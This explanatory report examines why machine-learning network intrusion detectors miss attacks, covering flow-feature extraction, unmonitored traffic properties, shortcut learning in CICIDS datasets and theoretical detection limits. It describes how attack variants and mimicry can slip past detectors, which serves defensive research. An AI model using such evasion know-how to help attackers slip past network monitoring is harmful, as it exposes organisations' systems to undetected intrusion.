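# How attacks evade machine-learning intrusion detection through traffic properties it does not monitor

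## What does a learned intrusion detector measure, and what does it leave out?

An intrusion detection system watches a computer or a network for signs of attack and raises an alert when it finds some. Unlike a firewall, which blocks connections that break fixed rules, it usually blocks nothing and leaves the response to the people who read its alerts. James P. Anderson outlined an early version in 1980, as a set of tools to help administrators review records of who had used a machine and which files they had opened. Many current systems watch network traffic instead, and learn from recorded examples what an attack looks like. Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues (2026), in *What is the Problem Space?*, point to the growing use of these learned systems in security operation centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's network.

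A learned detector's model receives only a list of measurements of the traffic, often a few dozen numbers per connection. A property that none of those numbers reflects cannot change the verdict. The choice of measurements therefore matters a good deal, as does the choice of attacks recorded for training.

### Signatures, classifiers and anomaly detectors

The simplest method is signature matching. An analyst writes a pattern, such as a sequence of bytes that a known exploit always contains, and the software checks traffic against a library of these patterns. This works well on known attacks but fails on attacks nobody has written a pattern for yet, and a small change to the bytes can be enough to break a match.

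To train a supervised classifier, people collect traffic, label each piece as harmless or as a particular attack, and give the labeled data to an algorithm that adjusts a model until its predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. A common model in this field is the random forest, a collection of decision trees that each apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the measurements. The forest's prediction is the answer that most of its trees give. No analyst has to write the detection rule, but somebody has to have recorded the attack, because the model learns what "SSH password guessing" looks like entirely from the recordings under that label.

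Anomaly detectors learn from harmless traffic and flag whatever departs from it, so in principle they can catch an attack that nobody has recorded. They can also raise false alarms when harmless traffic changes, as with a new application or an unusual backup, and they may miss an attack that resembles ordinary use.

### From a login attempt to a verdict

Suppose a person or program opens a connection to a company's server through SSH, the usual protocol for logging in to a machine remotely, and tries a username and password. The sender's operating system turns this action into packets, blocks of data that each have a header with addresses and bookkeeping and, often, a payload with content. Some information is already lost at this step, because packets carry the effects of the action but do not reliably show which program the sender ran, with which settings, or why.

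A router or switch on the network path copies packets to the detector. In *Toward Generating a New Intrusion Detection Dataset and Intrusion Traffic Characterization*, Sharafaldin, Lashkari and Ghorbani (2018) captured traffic for the benchmark dataset CICIDS2017 by setting one port on the victim network's main switch to mirror all traffic in and out. Such a capture misses traffic that takes another route. Verkerken and colleagues argue that a realistic attacker controls a host but has no access to the router, the software that summarises the packets, or the model.

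That software produces flow records, each of which summarises one connection. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021) read the source code of CICFlowMeter, the flow extractor behind CICIDS2017, to see how it builds these records. CICFlowMeter groups packets that have the same source and destination addresses, source and destination ports (numbers that direct a packet to a particular program on a machine) and transport protocol. It treats both directions as a single flow and labels the direction of the first packet as forward. A record closes when the connection ends or a time limit runs out. The limit for CICIDS2017 was 120 seconds, so a connection that stays open for ten minutes becomes several records.

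CICFlowMeter then computes features from each flow, which are the properties that a model can receive as input. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS* lists more than 80 features. They include the duration, the number and size of packets each way, the gaps between packets, the time the connection spent active and idle, and counts of the control flags that open, close or reset a connection. CICFlowMeter mostly summarizes sizes and gaps by their minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation.

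This step discards the packets' content and order. If one connection's forward packets measure 100, 100, 500 and 500 bytes, and another's measure 100, 500, 100 and 500, both have the same count, total, minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation. The packet-size statistics therefore cannot distinguish the two connections, though other features might.

Researchers usually delete some columns before training. Engelen and colleagues advise removing the addresses, the source port and the timestamp, since a model could otherwise learn which machine was the attacker in one particular recording (an instance of shortcut learning). The advice is sound, but deleting these columns also removes the information that links one record to another. Repetition distinguishes a password-guessing attack from the everyday mistyping of SSH passwords, and a model that judges each record alone receives no count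 of earlier attempts. Designers can add such a count as a feature, but CICFlowMeter's published list has no tally of earlier connections from the same address.

Finally, the model turns the numbers into a label, or into a score that triggers an alert above some threshold. An operator can go back and investigate a connection classified as an attack, but nobody has a reason to look again at one classified as harmless unless another system flags it.

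### The TCP receive window and HTTP headers

Two properties of traffic come up repeatedly in the study of missed attacks, and flow records handle them quite differently.

TCP is the protocol that delivers SSH traffic and much web traffic completely and in order. A computer receiving data over TCP sets aside memory for bytes its programs have not yet read. To keep the other side from filling that memory by sending too fast, each side keeps reporting how much more data it can accept. This amount, the TCP receive window, rises and falls during a connection. Its starting value depends largely on the operating system and its settings, so two machines doing exactly the same thing may report different windows.

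When a browser requests a web page, it sends the server a set of named fields called HTTP headers. One identifies the browser, another lists the user's preferred languages, and another indicates whether the connection should stay open. The server's response has its own headers. The program that sends the request fills in the request headers, and many of them can contain any text and the server will still answer normally.

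CICFlowMeter records the initial window size in each direction, but not how the window changes afterwards. When Sharafaldin and colleagues ranked the features by their usefulness for detecting each attack, the initial forward window came first for password guessing against SSH and against FTP, an older protocol for transferring files. This may reflect the attacking machine rather than the attack itself. More basic flow records hold the addresses, ports, protocol, and byte and packet counts, but leave out the window. For a detector that runs on such records, window size is an unmonitored dimension, meaning a property that an attacker can vary and that is not among the model's features. A detector that uses CICFlowMeter's features can monitor the initial window size.

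CICFlowMeter's feature list does not include HTTP header values. Some of its features have "header" in their description, but these count the bytes of packet headers, which hold each packet's addressing and bookkeeping data and are separate from the fields of a web request. The omission makes sense because flow records have to describe every kind of traffic in the same columns, whereas an HTTP header value is free text that exists in only one application. The text affects the record only through the number of bytes it takes up.

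Encryption would hide the values even from an extractor built to read them. HTTPS, the protected form of HTTP, encrypts the whole request before TCP sends it, so a sensor without the keys cannot read it. In 2018 Sharafaldin and colleagues estimated that HTTPS made up nearly 70% of network traffic, and they criticized an earlier benchmark for containing none. The TCP window stays readable because HTTPS encrypts the data TCP carries but not TCP's own fields. Packet sizes and timing also remain visible, which is one reason detectors for encrypted traffic rely on them so heavily.

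### What the attacks do to a server

In a brute-force login attack, the attacker tries one password after another, often from a list of likely words, until the server accepts one or the list runs out. Checking and refusing each guess takes the server some work, but the main harm comes from a successful guess, which gives the attacker access to a valid account. On the network, the attack tends to appear as many similar exchanges with the same login service.

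A flooding denial-of-service attack aims to make a server unavailable by sending it far more requests than it can process, so that legitimate users wait or get no answer. In the distributed form, many machines send requests at once, often computers that the attacker has taken over. Such an attack is conspicuous by its total volume, although a single connection may look unremarkable.

Slow denial-of-service attacks reach the same goal with little traffic. A web server can keep only a limited number of connections open at a time, and the attacker occupies them all with requests that never finish, so other visitors cannot connect. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity notes that a single machine can disable a web server this way with minimal bandwidth. An alarm triggered by high traffic volume would have little to detect. For both slow attacks in CICIDS2017, Sharafaldin and colleagues found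 that the most useful features measured timing, with flow duration first, followed by measures of active time or of the gaps between packets.

### What counts as evasion

The US standards agency NIST maintains a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. NIST (2025) places evasion at the deployment stage, after training has finished, whereas poisoning interferes with the training itself. In an evasion attack, the adversary aims to generate adversarial examples, which are inputs whose classification the adversary can change, often by altering them only slightly. Against an intrusion detector, evasion means getting attack traffic classified as harmless. This report uses the 2025 edition because the draft successor, open for comment until December 18, 2026, concentrates on attacks on agentic systems, according to NIST (2026).

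Much of the early research behind this definition concerned images, where an attacker can change individual pixels without a person noticing. Attackers have less freedom with network traffic. NIST points out that adversarial examples in cybersecurity must satisfy the application's constraints, so the altered attack must still be valid traffic and still work as an attack.

Evasion also seems cruder in the field than in the laboratory. NIST's taxonomy cites a case study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than computing optimal changes.

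Something similar can happen with network attacks, even without intent. Someone who guesses passwords with a different program or from a different operating system produces an attack variant, which is the same kind of attack with the same goal but a different tool, setting or environment. They may not know the detector exists. NIST's definition depends on the adversary's goal, so an accidental miss arguably falls outside it, but the defender gets no alert in either case.

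### The recordings behind the models

Labelled traffic is scarce because organisations can rarely share recordings of their own networks, and anonymising a recording removes detail that a detector might need. Researchers therefore rely on traffic staged for research, and two datasets from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity at the University of New Brunswick are among the most widely used.

Sharafaldin and colleagues created CICIDS2017 using a victim network of three servers and ten PCs and a separate attack network of four machines. Software imitated the web, email, login and file-transfer habits of 25 users. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)* contains the captured packets and flow records from five days in July 2017. Monday's traffic is all harmless, which makes it suitable for training anomaly detectors. The other days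 also include password guessing, flooding and slow denial-of-service attacks, attacks on web applications, port scans, botnet traffic, infiltration from inside the network, and Heartbleed, an exploit that reads a vulnerable server's memory.

CICIDS2018 is a similar dataset, produced on Amazon's cloud with Canada's Communications Security Establishment. Its network is much larger, with 420 machines and 30 servers on the victim's side and 50 machines on the attacker's, but the attacks are similar and the harmless traffic again comes from simulated users.

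In both datasets, the makers labelled flows by schedule, giving an attack's name to any flow between the attacker's and victim's addresses during that attack's time slot. Engelen and colleagues later found errors in the labels, the flow records and one of the attacks. York University's *Large-Scale Intrusion Detection Dataset (BCCC-CSE-CIC-IDS2018)* provides a relabelled version of the 2018 data.

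The schedules also show how narrow the recordings are.

| Attack | Recorded in CICIDS2017 | Recorded in CICIDS2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Password guessing, FTP | 60 minutes | 97 minutes |
| Password guessing, SSH | 60 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Slow denial of service, first tool | 23 minutes | 41 minutes |
| Slow denial of service, second tool | 21 minutes | 56 minutes |

In each of these sessions, one machine attacked one server, and both datasets used the same password-guessing program. A classifier trained on CICIDS2017 therefore learns SSH brute force only from an hour of one program running on one computer. Engelen and colleagues add that the documentation does not record whether the operators varied the program's settings during that hour.

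### Recall, precision and false alarms

Three figures describe how well a detector does. Recall is the share of attack records that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless records that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged records that really are attacks. With TP for attacks flagged, FN for attacks missed, FP for harmless records flagged and TN for harmless records passed over:

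- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)

If a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate processes 100,000 flow records, the usefulness of its alerts depends on how many of those records are attacks.

| | Attacks are rare (0.1%) | Attacks are common (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack records | 100 | 20,000 |
| Harmless records | 99,900 | 80,000 |
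| Attacks flagged | 95 | 19,000 |
| Harmless records flagged | 999 | 800 |
| Precision | 8.7% | 96% |

The detector is the same in both columns. Where attacks are rare, an operator has to check 1,094 alerts to find 95 real ones, and may well stop reading them. The right-hand column is close to the make-up of CICIDS2017, where attacks account for about a fifth of the 2.8 million original flow records by Engelen and colleagues' counts. High precision on that benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the share of alerts that are false on a network where attacks are much rarer.

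Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is even more misleading. The detector's accuracy in the left-hand column is 99.0%, but a detector that never raised an alert would reach 99.9%.

Recall is the natural measure for studying evasion because it does not depend on how common attacks are, but it covers only the attacks in the test. Sharafaldin and colleagues' random forest reached a recall of 0.97 and a precision of 0.98 on CICIDS2017, which says nothing about attacks missing from that recording. Averages can also hide failures on some of the recorded attacks, because the classes differ so much in size. The original flow records include 230,124 from one flooding tool, 5,898 from SSH password guessing and 11 from Heartbleed. When Engelen and colleagues tested a random forest on these records, its average recall was 0.99, but its recall for botnet traffic was 0.45.

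## Why does a detector miss an attack that differs from its training data?

Missed attacks all look the same to an operator, who gets no alert, but they can have different causes. An attack may produce the same record as harmless traffic because the two differ only in properties the detector doesn't monitor. Or its record may differ from both harmless traffic and every attack in the training data, so the model has no comparable example. Researchers call such an input out-of-distribution. An attacker can also change a setting that no feature records, and that change can alter packet counts or timing, which the features do record.

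The remedy depends on why the detector missed the attack. More training examples cannot help it distinguish an attack from harmless traffic if their records are identical, but if the existing features already separate the two, an extra feature may be unnecessary.

### Identical records

Write x for a piece of traffic, such as one SSH session, and φ(x) for the list of feature values that the extractor computes from it. The trained model f turns this list into a verdict, f(φ(x)). For two sessions x and x′ with the same feature values, the verdict must also be the same:

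- if φ(x) = φ(x′), then f(φ(x)) = f(φ(x′))

This holds for any model, regardless of its size or training, because f receives the same input for both sessions. A model with built-in randomness might give different verdicts, but the probability of an alert would be the same for both. If a detector classifies a minute of traffic at once, x stands for that minute and φ(x) for all the numbers computed from it.

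Changing only an unmonitored property of an attack that the detector already catches does not help the attacker, because the feature values stay the same and the detector catches the new version too. So if an unchanged detector catches an attack but misses a variant of it, at least one feature value must have changed. An unmonitored difference helps the attacker only when nothing else distinguishes the attack from traffic that the detector lets through.

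In an invented example, a detector receives ten attack sessions and 1,000 harmless ones, all with the same record. Their HTTP headers may differ, but the detector has no feature that reflects them. If it flags the record, it catches all ten attacks and raises 1,000 false alarms, for a precision of 1%. If it passes the record, it misses every attack and its accuracy is 99%. Flagging half the sessions at random would on average catch five attacks and raise 500 false alarms, so precision would still be 1%.

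A training algorithm that minimises the number of errors will pass this record, because doing so produces ten errors instead of 1,000. It would flag the record only if the designer weighted a missed attack more than 100 times as heavily as a false alarm.

A detector can miss an attack because its designers chose to monitor only what they expected an attacker to change. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) presents two detectors that check the time between packets for signs of evasion, because the attack it studies changes only that timing. The paper acknowledges that an attacker who altered other header fields or the payload, while keeping the timing close to normal, might evade both detectors.

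### The limit on any detector

Attacks and harmless traffic usually have some records in common, but not all. Let A be the distribution of records from attacks, and B the distribution of records from harmless traffic. Any detector flags some set S of the possible records and passes the rest. Its recall is A(S), the share of attack records in S, and its false positive rate is B(S), the share of harmless records in S.

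The total variation distance between A and B, written TV(A, B), is the largest difference A(S) − B(S) that any choice of S can produce. The limit follows directly:

- recall − false positive rate = A(S) − B(S) ≤ TV(A, B)

The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between A and B over all possible records. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no record in common. A detector reaches the ceiling by flagging every record that makes up a larger share of attacks than of harmless sessions.

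In the invented example, both distributions consist of a single record, so the distance is 0 and no detector can do better than chance. Suppose the same sessions are part of a larger test with 100 attacks and 10,000 harmless sessions, and the remaining 90 attacks share no records with harmless traffic. The distance is then 0.9, but the detector must still either flag the shared record or let it pass.

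| | Flag the shared record | Pass the shared record |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed | 0 | 10 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 0 |
| Recall | 100% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 0% |
| Recall minus false positive rate | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If the ten attacks missed in the right-hand column are all of one kind, the detector will miss that kind every time. Most people would still prefer that column, and its 90% recall with no false alarms would look excellent in a paper.

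Dropping a feature can never improve the best achievable detection performance. A detector that receives 80 features can ignore one of them and match any detector that uses the other 79, so the best detector with 80 features is at least as good as the best with 79. Dropping a feature may make previously distinct records identical, which brings the distributions of attack and benign traffic closer together or leaves the distance between them unchanged.

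Engelen and colleagues advise removing addresses and timestamps before training. This can improve a model even if it lowers the ceiling, because the ceiling describes the best possible detector, and a trained model can fall well short of that if it learns shortcuts from those columns.

Adding a feature can raise a detector's best achievable accuracy and never lowers it, but the trained model benefits only if the training data include both attacks and harmless sessions across the range of values that will occur in use. If the new feature has the same value in every training session, a decision tree cannot split on it and will never use it. If all the recorded attacks come from one machine with one initial window size, the model may learn to identify attacks by that size and miss those from a machine with a different one.

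In 2006 Gu, Fogla and colleagues, in *Towards an Information-Theoretic Framework for Analyzing Intrusion Detection Systems*, proved a closely related limit. They treat detection as a chain that runs from data to features to alert, and ask how much the alert reveals about the true state of the traffic. If X is the true state (normal or attack) and Y is the detector's output, they define the detector's capability as

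- C_ID = I(X; Y) / H(X)

H(X) is the uncertainty about X before seeing the output, and the mutual information, I(X; Y), is how much the output reduces that uncertainty. A capability of 1 means that the output removes all the uncertainty, and 0 means that it removes none, as with the 1,010 identical records.

The original information is set to 1. Gu and colleagues call the amount left after computing the features C_R. The classifier then loses some more, leaving C_ID, which can never exceed C_R. Designers can compare the two losses to see whether the features or the classifier limits detection more. Unlike total variation distance, this measure also depends on how common attacks are.

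Both limits apply to particular distributions of traffic, which researchers have to estimate from recordings. A different attack program may produce a different A, with its own ceiling, so a favourable estimate for the recorded attacks may not hold for unrecorded variants.

Combining detectors that receive different information can raise the limit. *Towards an information-theoretic framework of intrusion detection for composed systems* (2022) notes that modern systems often do this to diversify their features, and offers a framework for evaluating the combinations. A combined system still has a limit, but φ now covers everything its detectors receive.

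### Feature values without examples

A trained detector can fail completely even where the ceiling is 1. In a second invented example, a decision tree applies one threshold to one feature, the number of packets in a session. The harmless training sessions have between 5 and 20 packets, and the attacks between 60 and 80. The algorithm sets the threshold at 40, halfway between the two groups, and the tree flags every session above it. The tree makes no errors on the training data.

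A variant of the attack then arrives with 30 packets per session. This is below the threshold of 40, so the tree classifies all of these sessions as harmless. If harmless traffic still has at most 20 packets per session, a threshold of 25 would separate it perfectly from the variant. But nothing in the training data favoured 25 over 40, because any threshold between 20 and 60 would have produced zero errors on that data.

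The tree's confidence score doesn't reveal the problem either. Trees commonly base this score on the training examples that fell on the same side of the threshold. Here those examples were all harmless, so the tree labels the variant harmless with 100% confidence. It would label a session with 5,000 packets an attack with equal confidence, although no training example had close to that many packets.

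Models with dozens of features have the same weakness. A standard classifier gives every input one of the labels it was trained on, and it has no label for inputs unlike anything in the training data. Where the training data has no examples, the label depends on how the algorithm happens to extend its decision boundaries. An input can also be unfamiliar because it combines familiar values in a new way. For example, long durations and low packet counts may each be common in the training data but never occur together.

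A detector can misclassify unfamiliar traffic in either direction, but the usual training data makes it likely to label an unfamiliar attack harmless. Recorded attacks are often repetitive, such as one program guessing passwords for an hour, so they occupy a small region of the feature space. A decision tree can isolate this region with a few successive tests, and a variant that fails any of them may end up in a branch dominated by harmless examples. Harmless records also outnumber attacks in CICIDS2017, and an algorithm that minimises total errors will tend to favour the larger class when the evidence is weak.

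Retraining can help show whether a detector missed an attack because it lacked examples or because it lacked information. *Improving Network Intrusion Detection Classifiers by Non-payload-Based Exploit-Independent Obfuscations* (Homoliak, Teknös and colleagues, 2018) describes experiments that changed how a network carried attack connections without changing the content of the exploits. The researchers expected this to change the feature values and make a correct verdict less likely. All five classifiers they tested lost recall, by 7.8% to 66.8%.

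Adding some of the altered attacks to the training data improved recall by between 4.21% and 73.3% and raised the false positive rate by at most 1.48%. So for many of these attacks, the features already contained enough information to detect them, but the original models had lacked suitable training examples. The targets were outdated services on virtual machines, so the size of the effect may differ on a live network.

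Detection also depends on how far a variant lies from the recorded attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) distinguishes robustness to altered versions of a known attack from the ability to detect attacks that were absent from training. Its robustness tests change the features of a known attack within fixed bounds. The tightest bound allows the typical modifiable feature to change by about 18%, and the loosest by a factor of about five. Passing such a test shows that a detector tolerates changes of that size to attacks it has learned. A new attack program is not limited by these bounds and may produce records that differ much more.

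An anomaly detector should in principle do better on unfamiliar input, since it needs no examples of attacks. In the packet-count example, it would flag any session outside the range 5 to 20, including the variant with 30 packets. But it would also flag a harmless file transfer with 30 packets, and it would miss a variant with 15. Where the records are identical, it has no advantage, since it receives the same features as the classifier.

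### Indirect changes to the features

The settings on an attacker's machine affect the packets it sends, and those packets determine the feature values. A setting can therefore affect the detector's decision without being a feature itself.

Basic flow records have no column for the TCP receive window, so a detector that uses only these records does not measure it directly. If a session transfers so little data that the window never fills, changing the window size may leave the record unchanged. But if the window is small enough to hold up the server's replies, the server has to wait or send the data in smaller portions. This can change the session's duration and the number and size of its packets, which the detector does measure.

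Verkerken and colleagues define a host-space perturbation as an alternative set of operations that achieves the same goal from the same attacker-controlled machines. The alternative does not have to evade detection to meet this definition. One of their examples is a port scan, which checks which services on a network respond. Running the scan more slowly produces different packets and flow records. In their experiments on SSH password guessing, changing one setting took a detector from perfect detection to none.

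A single change on the host tends to affect several features at once. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) credits Pierazzi and colleagues with the term "side-effect features" for the unintended changes that come from modifying a real object to change a particular feature. A feature-space perturbation, which edits the model's input numbers directly, can omit these side effects. According to the paper, success rates in feature space therefore systematically overestimate what attackers can achieve in practice.

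Side effects can hinder an attacker, but they may also help by moving a record into a region without training examples, even if the attacker knows nothing about the features. Tests that hold some features fixed can miss this. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* leaves the server's responses and the initial window sizes unchanged, on the principle that attackers control what their own machine sends and when, but not how the victim answers. That is a sensible limit on direct control, but a server responds to what it receives, so its side of the record may well change if the attacker's machine behaves differently.

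Even when a setting shifts an attack's features, the detector will still catch the attack if the new records fall among those of known attacks. The only way to tell is to run the variant and check where its records fall.

### Blind spots in earlier detectors

Researchers studied these gaps long before learned detectors became common in security operation centres. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, argued that network traffic does not contain enough information to establish what is happening on the connected machines. A monitor is usually a separate computer, often at a different point in the network, so it cannot reliably predict whether the target will receive a given packet or how the target will process it. Two different events on the target can therefore look identical to the monitor even before the detector computes any features.

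Ptacek and Newsham found weaknesses of this kind in all four of the popular commercial systems they tested. Those systems matched signatures, so the results do not show how well a classifier handles unfamiliar attacks. But a learned detector that monitors the same traffic starts with the same incomplete information.

A detector that runs on the target itself can avoid part of this problem, because the operating system can report what each program does. Stide, a well-known example from the University of New Mexico, monitors system calls, which are requests a program makes to the operating system, such as to open a file. It stores short sequences of calls from normal operation and treats any sequence it hasn't stored as an anomaly.

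Tan and Maxion's *Why 6?* examines the operational limits of this design, including the choice of sequence length. Suppose that in normal operation call A is sometimes followed by B, and B by C, but the sequence A-B-C never occurs. A detector that compares pairs of calls will not flag A-B-C, because both pairs appear in its training data. Comparing three calls at a time would solve this case, but the same problem can recur with longer sequences.

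Tan, Killourhy and Maxion argued in *Undermining an Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection System Using Common Exploits* (2002) that attackers could identify such a blind region and make common attacks fit inside it. This limits the advantage of anomaly detectors, because an attack can be new as a whole and still consist entirely of pieces that the detector has stored as normal.

Working independently, Wagner and Soto (2002) pointed out in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* that almost all host-based systems at the time ignored the arguments of system calls, which specify details such as which file to open and whether to read or change it. A program reading a routine library file and an attacker opening the password file to alter it could therefore make calls that these systems did not distinguish. In the earlier notation, the two actions had the same φ.

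Wagner and Soto suggested monitoring the calls' arguments, which calls fail, and the error codes they return. They also recommended keeping the database of normal behaviour as small and precise as possible, since a larger one gives attackers more to imitate. That advice is hard to reconcile with avoiding false alarms, because a designer would want to include as much harmless behaviour as possible to prevent them.

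The researchers' evidence came from one exploit, one vulnerable application and one detector. They checked that the detector's database would accept the altered sequence of calls, but did not run the altered attack against a protected machine. They thought this showed that a risk existed, but not how large it was.

By 2010 researchers had proposed many network anomaly detectors, but few organisations relied on them in daily operation. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson explained this by arguing that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at discovering something new, which is what people hoped to get from anomaly detection. Treating everything unfamiliar as hostile works only if the training data cover nearly all harmless traffic, and real network traffic varies too much for that. Even a correctly detected anomaly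 may be harmless, so an operator has to work out what it means. Sommer and Paxson recommended giving a detector a narrow, well-defined task and finding out why it works, not just whether it scores well.

They thought sophisticated evasion of a learned detector was a small risk in many environments, because it takes effort and expertise and most attackers do not select their victims individually. That may be right about attackers who study a detector to defeat it, but it applies less well to attack variants, which can fall outside the training data without that effort.

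## Should window size and header values be given to the model?

Adding window size to a detector's features can only raise the best performance it could achieve. But in the usual recordings, one or a few machines carried out the attacks, so a trained model may learn to recognise those machines by their window size. Leaving the feature out prevents this, but also removes whatever window size reveals about the attack itself.

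Before training detectors on CICIDS2017 and CICIDS2018, Verkerken and colleagues removed the initial window size in both directions as a known source of shortcuts, along with addresses and timestamps. They also replaced each port number with one of three broad categories. Most of their detectors still missed a variant of SSH password guessing, so a window-size shortcut cannot explain that failure. Their experiments do not show whether a detector given window size would have caught the variant.

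### Learning the machine instead of the attack

A model has learned a shortcut when it relies on a pattern that separates the classes only because of how the dataset was made. D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues (2022), in *Establishing the Contaminating Effect of Metadata Feature Inclusion*, trace shortcut learning to data that cover too little of the problem, or to artefacts of the recording process. Such a model does well on test records from the same dataset, because they contain the same artefacts, and does worse on traffic from elsewhere.

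Suppose every attack in a recording comes from a computer with initial window size A, and every harmless session from computers with size B. A decision tree can classify every record correctly with one split on window size, so it needs no other features. On a real network, 300 of 1,000 harmless sessions might come from computers with size A, and 60 of 100 attacks from computers with size B. The tree would then raise 300 false alarms and miss 60 attacks, for a false positive rate of 30% and a recall of 40%.

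*A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (Atif and Ali, 2026) describes the same problem with another packet field, the time-to-live. The sender's operating system sets this counter to a default value, and each router on the path lowers it by one. The value on arrival therefore hints at the sender's operating system and distance. In UNSW-NB15, a benchmark from the University of New South Wales, the attacks and the harmless traffic came from different machines, so a model can tell them apart by time-to-live without learning anything about attacks.

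Timestamps show how large the effect can be. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (Roy and Minu, 2026) studied a dataset of smart-device traffic in which each type of attack was recorded in its own period. One attack was ARP spoofing, which diverts local traffic through the attacker's machine. With 55 features describing the traffic's behaviour, a model based on decision trees detected 36% of the ARP spoofing records. Adding timestamps raised this to 99.5%, but the times of past attacks don't help a model detect new ones.

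Window size is a harder case than a timestamp, because it also affects how a connection behaves.

### What a port number alone can predict

D'hooge and colleagues measured how well a model could perform using a single suspect feature, the destination port. Researchers often delete the addresses but keep the port because it indicates the service under attack. The paper lists 29 published articles that kept the port, an equivalent field or other identifying data.

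For each of ten datasets, the researchers kept only the destination port and the label. (NSL-KDD has the name of the service instead of the port.) They merged all attacks into one class and drew equal numbers of attack and harmless records, so that guessing would be 50% accurate. They then trained a random forest of ten trees on 80% of these records and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times. Results were often only slightly worse when they trained on just 20% of the records.

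| Test | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017, all attacks | 91.8% | 99.1% |
| CICIDS2017, password guessing | 99.6% | 100% |
| CICIDS2018, all attacks | 89.7% | 93.3% |
| CICIDS2018, password guessing | 100% | 100% |
| CIC-DoS2017, denial of service against web servers | 71.6% | 100% |
| ISCX-IDS2012, distributed denial of service | 57.9% | 100% |

The paper gives the overall range as 70 to 100%, but some results fall below it, including 66.3% for ISCX-IDS2012 as a whole.

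The scores depend mainly on whether the attacks and the simulated users contacted the same services. Users in these datasets browse the web, so a web server's port is little help in telling whether a connection is an attack. Hardly any of the harmless traffic went to the services that the password-guessing attacks targeted. A model can therefore score almost perfectly by flagging every connection to those services, but on a real network it would also flag administrators' ordinary logins.

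Equal class sizes hide part of this problem. D'hooge and colleagues also tested each model on the records left over from the larger class. In CICIDS2017, these records were harmless, but the port-only model flagged 15.4% of them as attacks. At that rate, 100,000 harmless connections would produce 15,400 false alarms.

D'hooge and colleagues recommend leaving the port out altogether because they conclude that dataset makers face a paradox. If the proportions of attack and harmless traffic match on every port, the port predicts nothing, and if they don't, it becomes a shortcut. With matched proportions, the port does predict nothing on its own, but it could still be useful in combination with other features. For instance, a packet size that is normal for a web server might be unusual for SSH, and a model without the port could not make that distinction.

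Some researchers still include the port as a feature. *Hybrid CNN-LSTM Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Prevention* (2026) calls port-targeting "a basic fingerprint of many attack types", since password guessing concentrates on login services. *Explainable AI-Driven Cyber Risk Analytics and Model Reliability Assessment* (2026) includes the port in a model of CICIDS2017 on the grounds that it helps distinguish abnormal activity on a service from legitimate use. But SSH attacks and legitimate SSH logins both have to reach the same service. The port therefore narrows down which attack might be under way, but the model needs other features to detect whether an attack is happening at all.

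Port scanning is an exception, because trying many ports is the attack itself. Researchers often score detectors by F1, which combines precision and recall:

- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a detector that received only the source and destination ports reached an F1 of 0.9997 for scans in the Kitsune dataset, averaged over the two classes. Those two features were not enough to identify the dataset's six other kinds of attack. For scans in CICIDS2017, the paper's detector reached 0.9996 using duration, packet counts and byte counts but no ports, so ports may not be necessary even for detecting scans.

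### Testing window size for the same fault

Features that describe a connection's behaviour can also contain shortcuts, which are harder to spot than an address or a date. *Discovering non-metadata contaminant features in intrusion detection datasets* (2022), a companion to the port study, uses a method based on "blind generalization" to find them, checking whether a model trained on one class of attack scores almost equally well on all the others. Password guessing and flooding behave very differently, so a feature that identifies both may reflect something about the laboratory rather than the attacks.

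The study found several such features in each of six widely used datasets, and some reached more than 90% balanced accuracy (the average of recall on attacks and on harmless traffic) by themselves. The method gives grounds for suspecting a feature but doesn't confirm the suspicion, because different attacks can share real properties, such as the regular pace of an automated program.

*Characterizing the Impact of Data-Damaged Models on Generalization Strength in Intrusion Detection* (D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues, 2023) ranks the initial forward window size as the second most discriminative feature in CICIDS2017, after the timestamp and ahead of the destination port. The backward window size, which the server announces, ranks lower.

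The same study trained models on the 2017 data and tested them on the 2018 data. The best results for password guessing came from models trained with all features, while the best results for denial of service against web servers came from models trained without the five most discriminative features, including the forward window size. The password-guessing result is weak evidence for keeping window size, because the same program produced the attacks in both datasets.

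Atif and Ali come closest to a direct test. They used two datasets, UNSW-NB15 and CICIDS2018, which have the same flow features but come from different networks. They trained a one-split model on each feature separately and marked features with an F1 above 0.90 as suspects. These included the largest window size each side announced during a connection. A high score could mean that a feature reflects either the attack or the machine, so they removed the suspects in stages and checked how well a model trained on UNSW-NB15 worked on CICIDS2018.

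| Features removed | F1 on UNSW-NB15 | F1 on CICIDS2018 | CICIDS2018 attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-live | 0.997 | 0.049 | 96.6% |
| Time-to-live and packet lengths | 0.997 | 0.028 | 98.5% |
| The above, both maximum windows and the server's TCP flags | 0.997 | 0.812 | 12.9% |

The last removal made a very large difference on the new network but almost none on UNSW-NB15, so a researcher who tested only on UNSW-NB15 would have had no reason to prefer the third model. But window size and the server's flags were removed together, so the experiment does not show which of them caused the problem on the new network, or what would have happened if the packet lengths had been kept.

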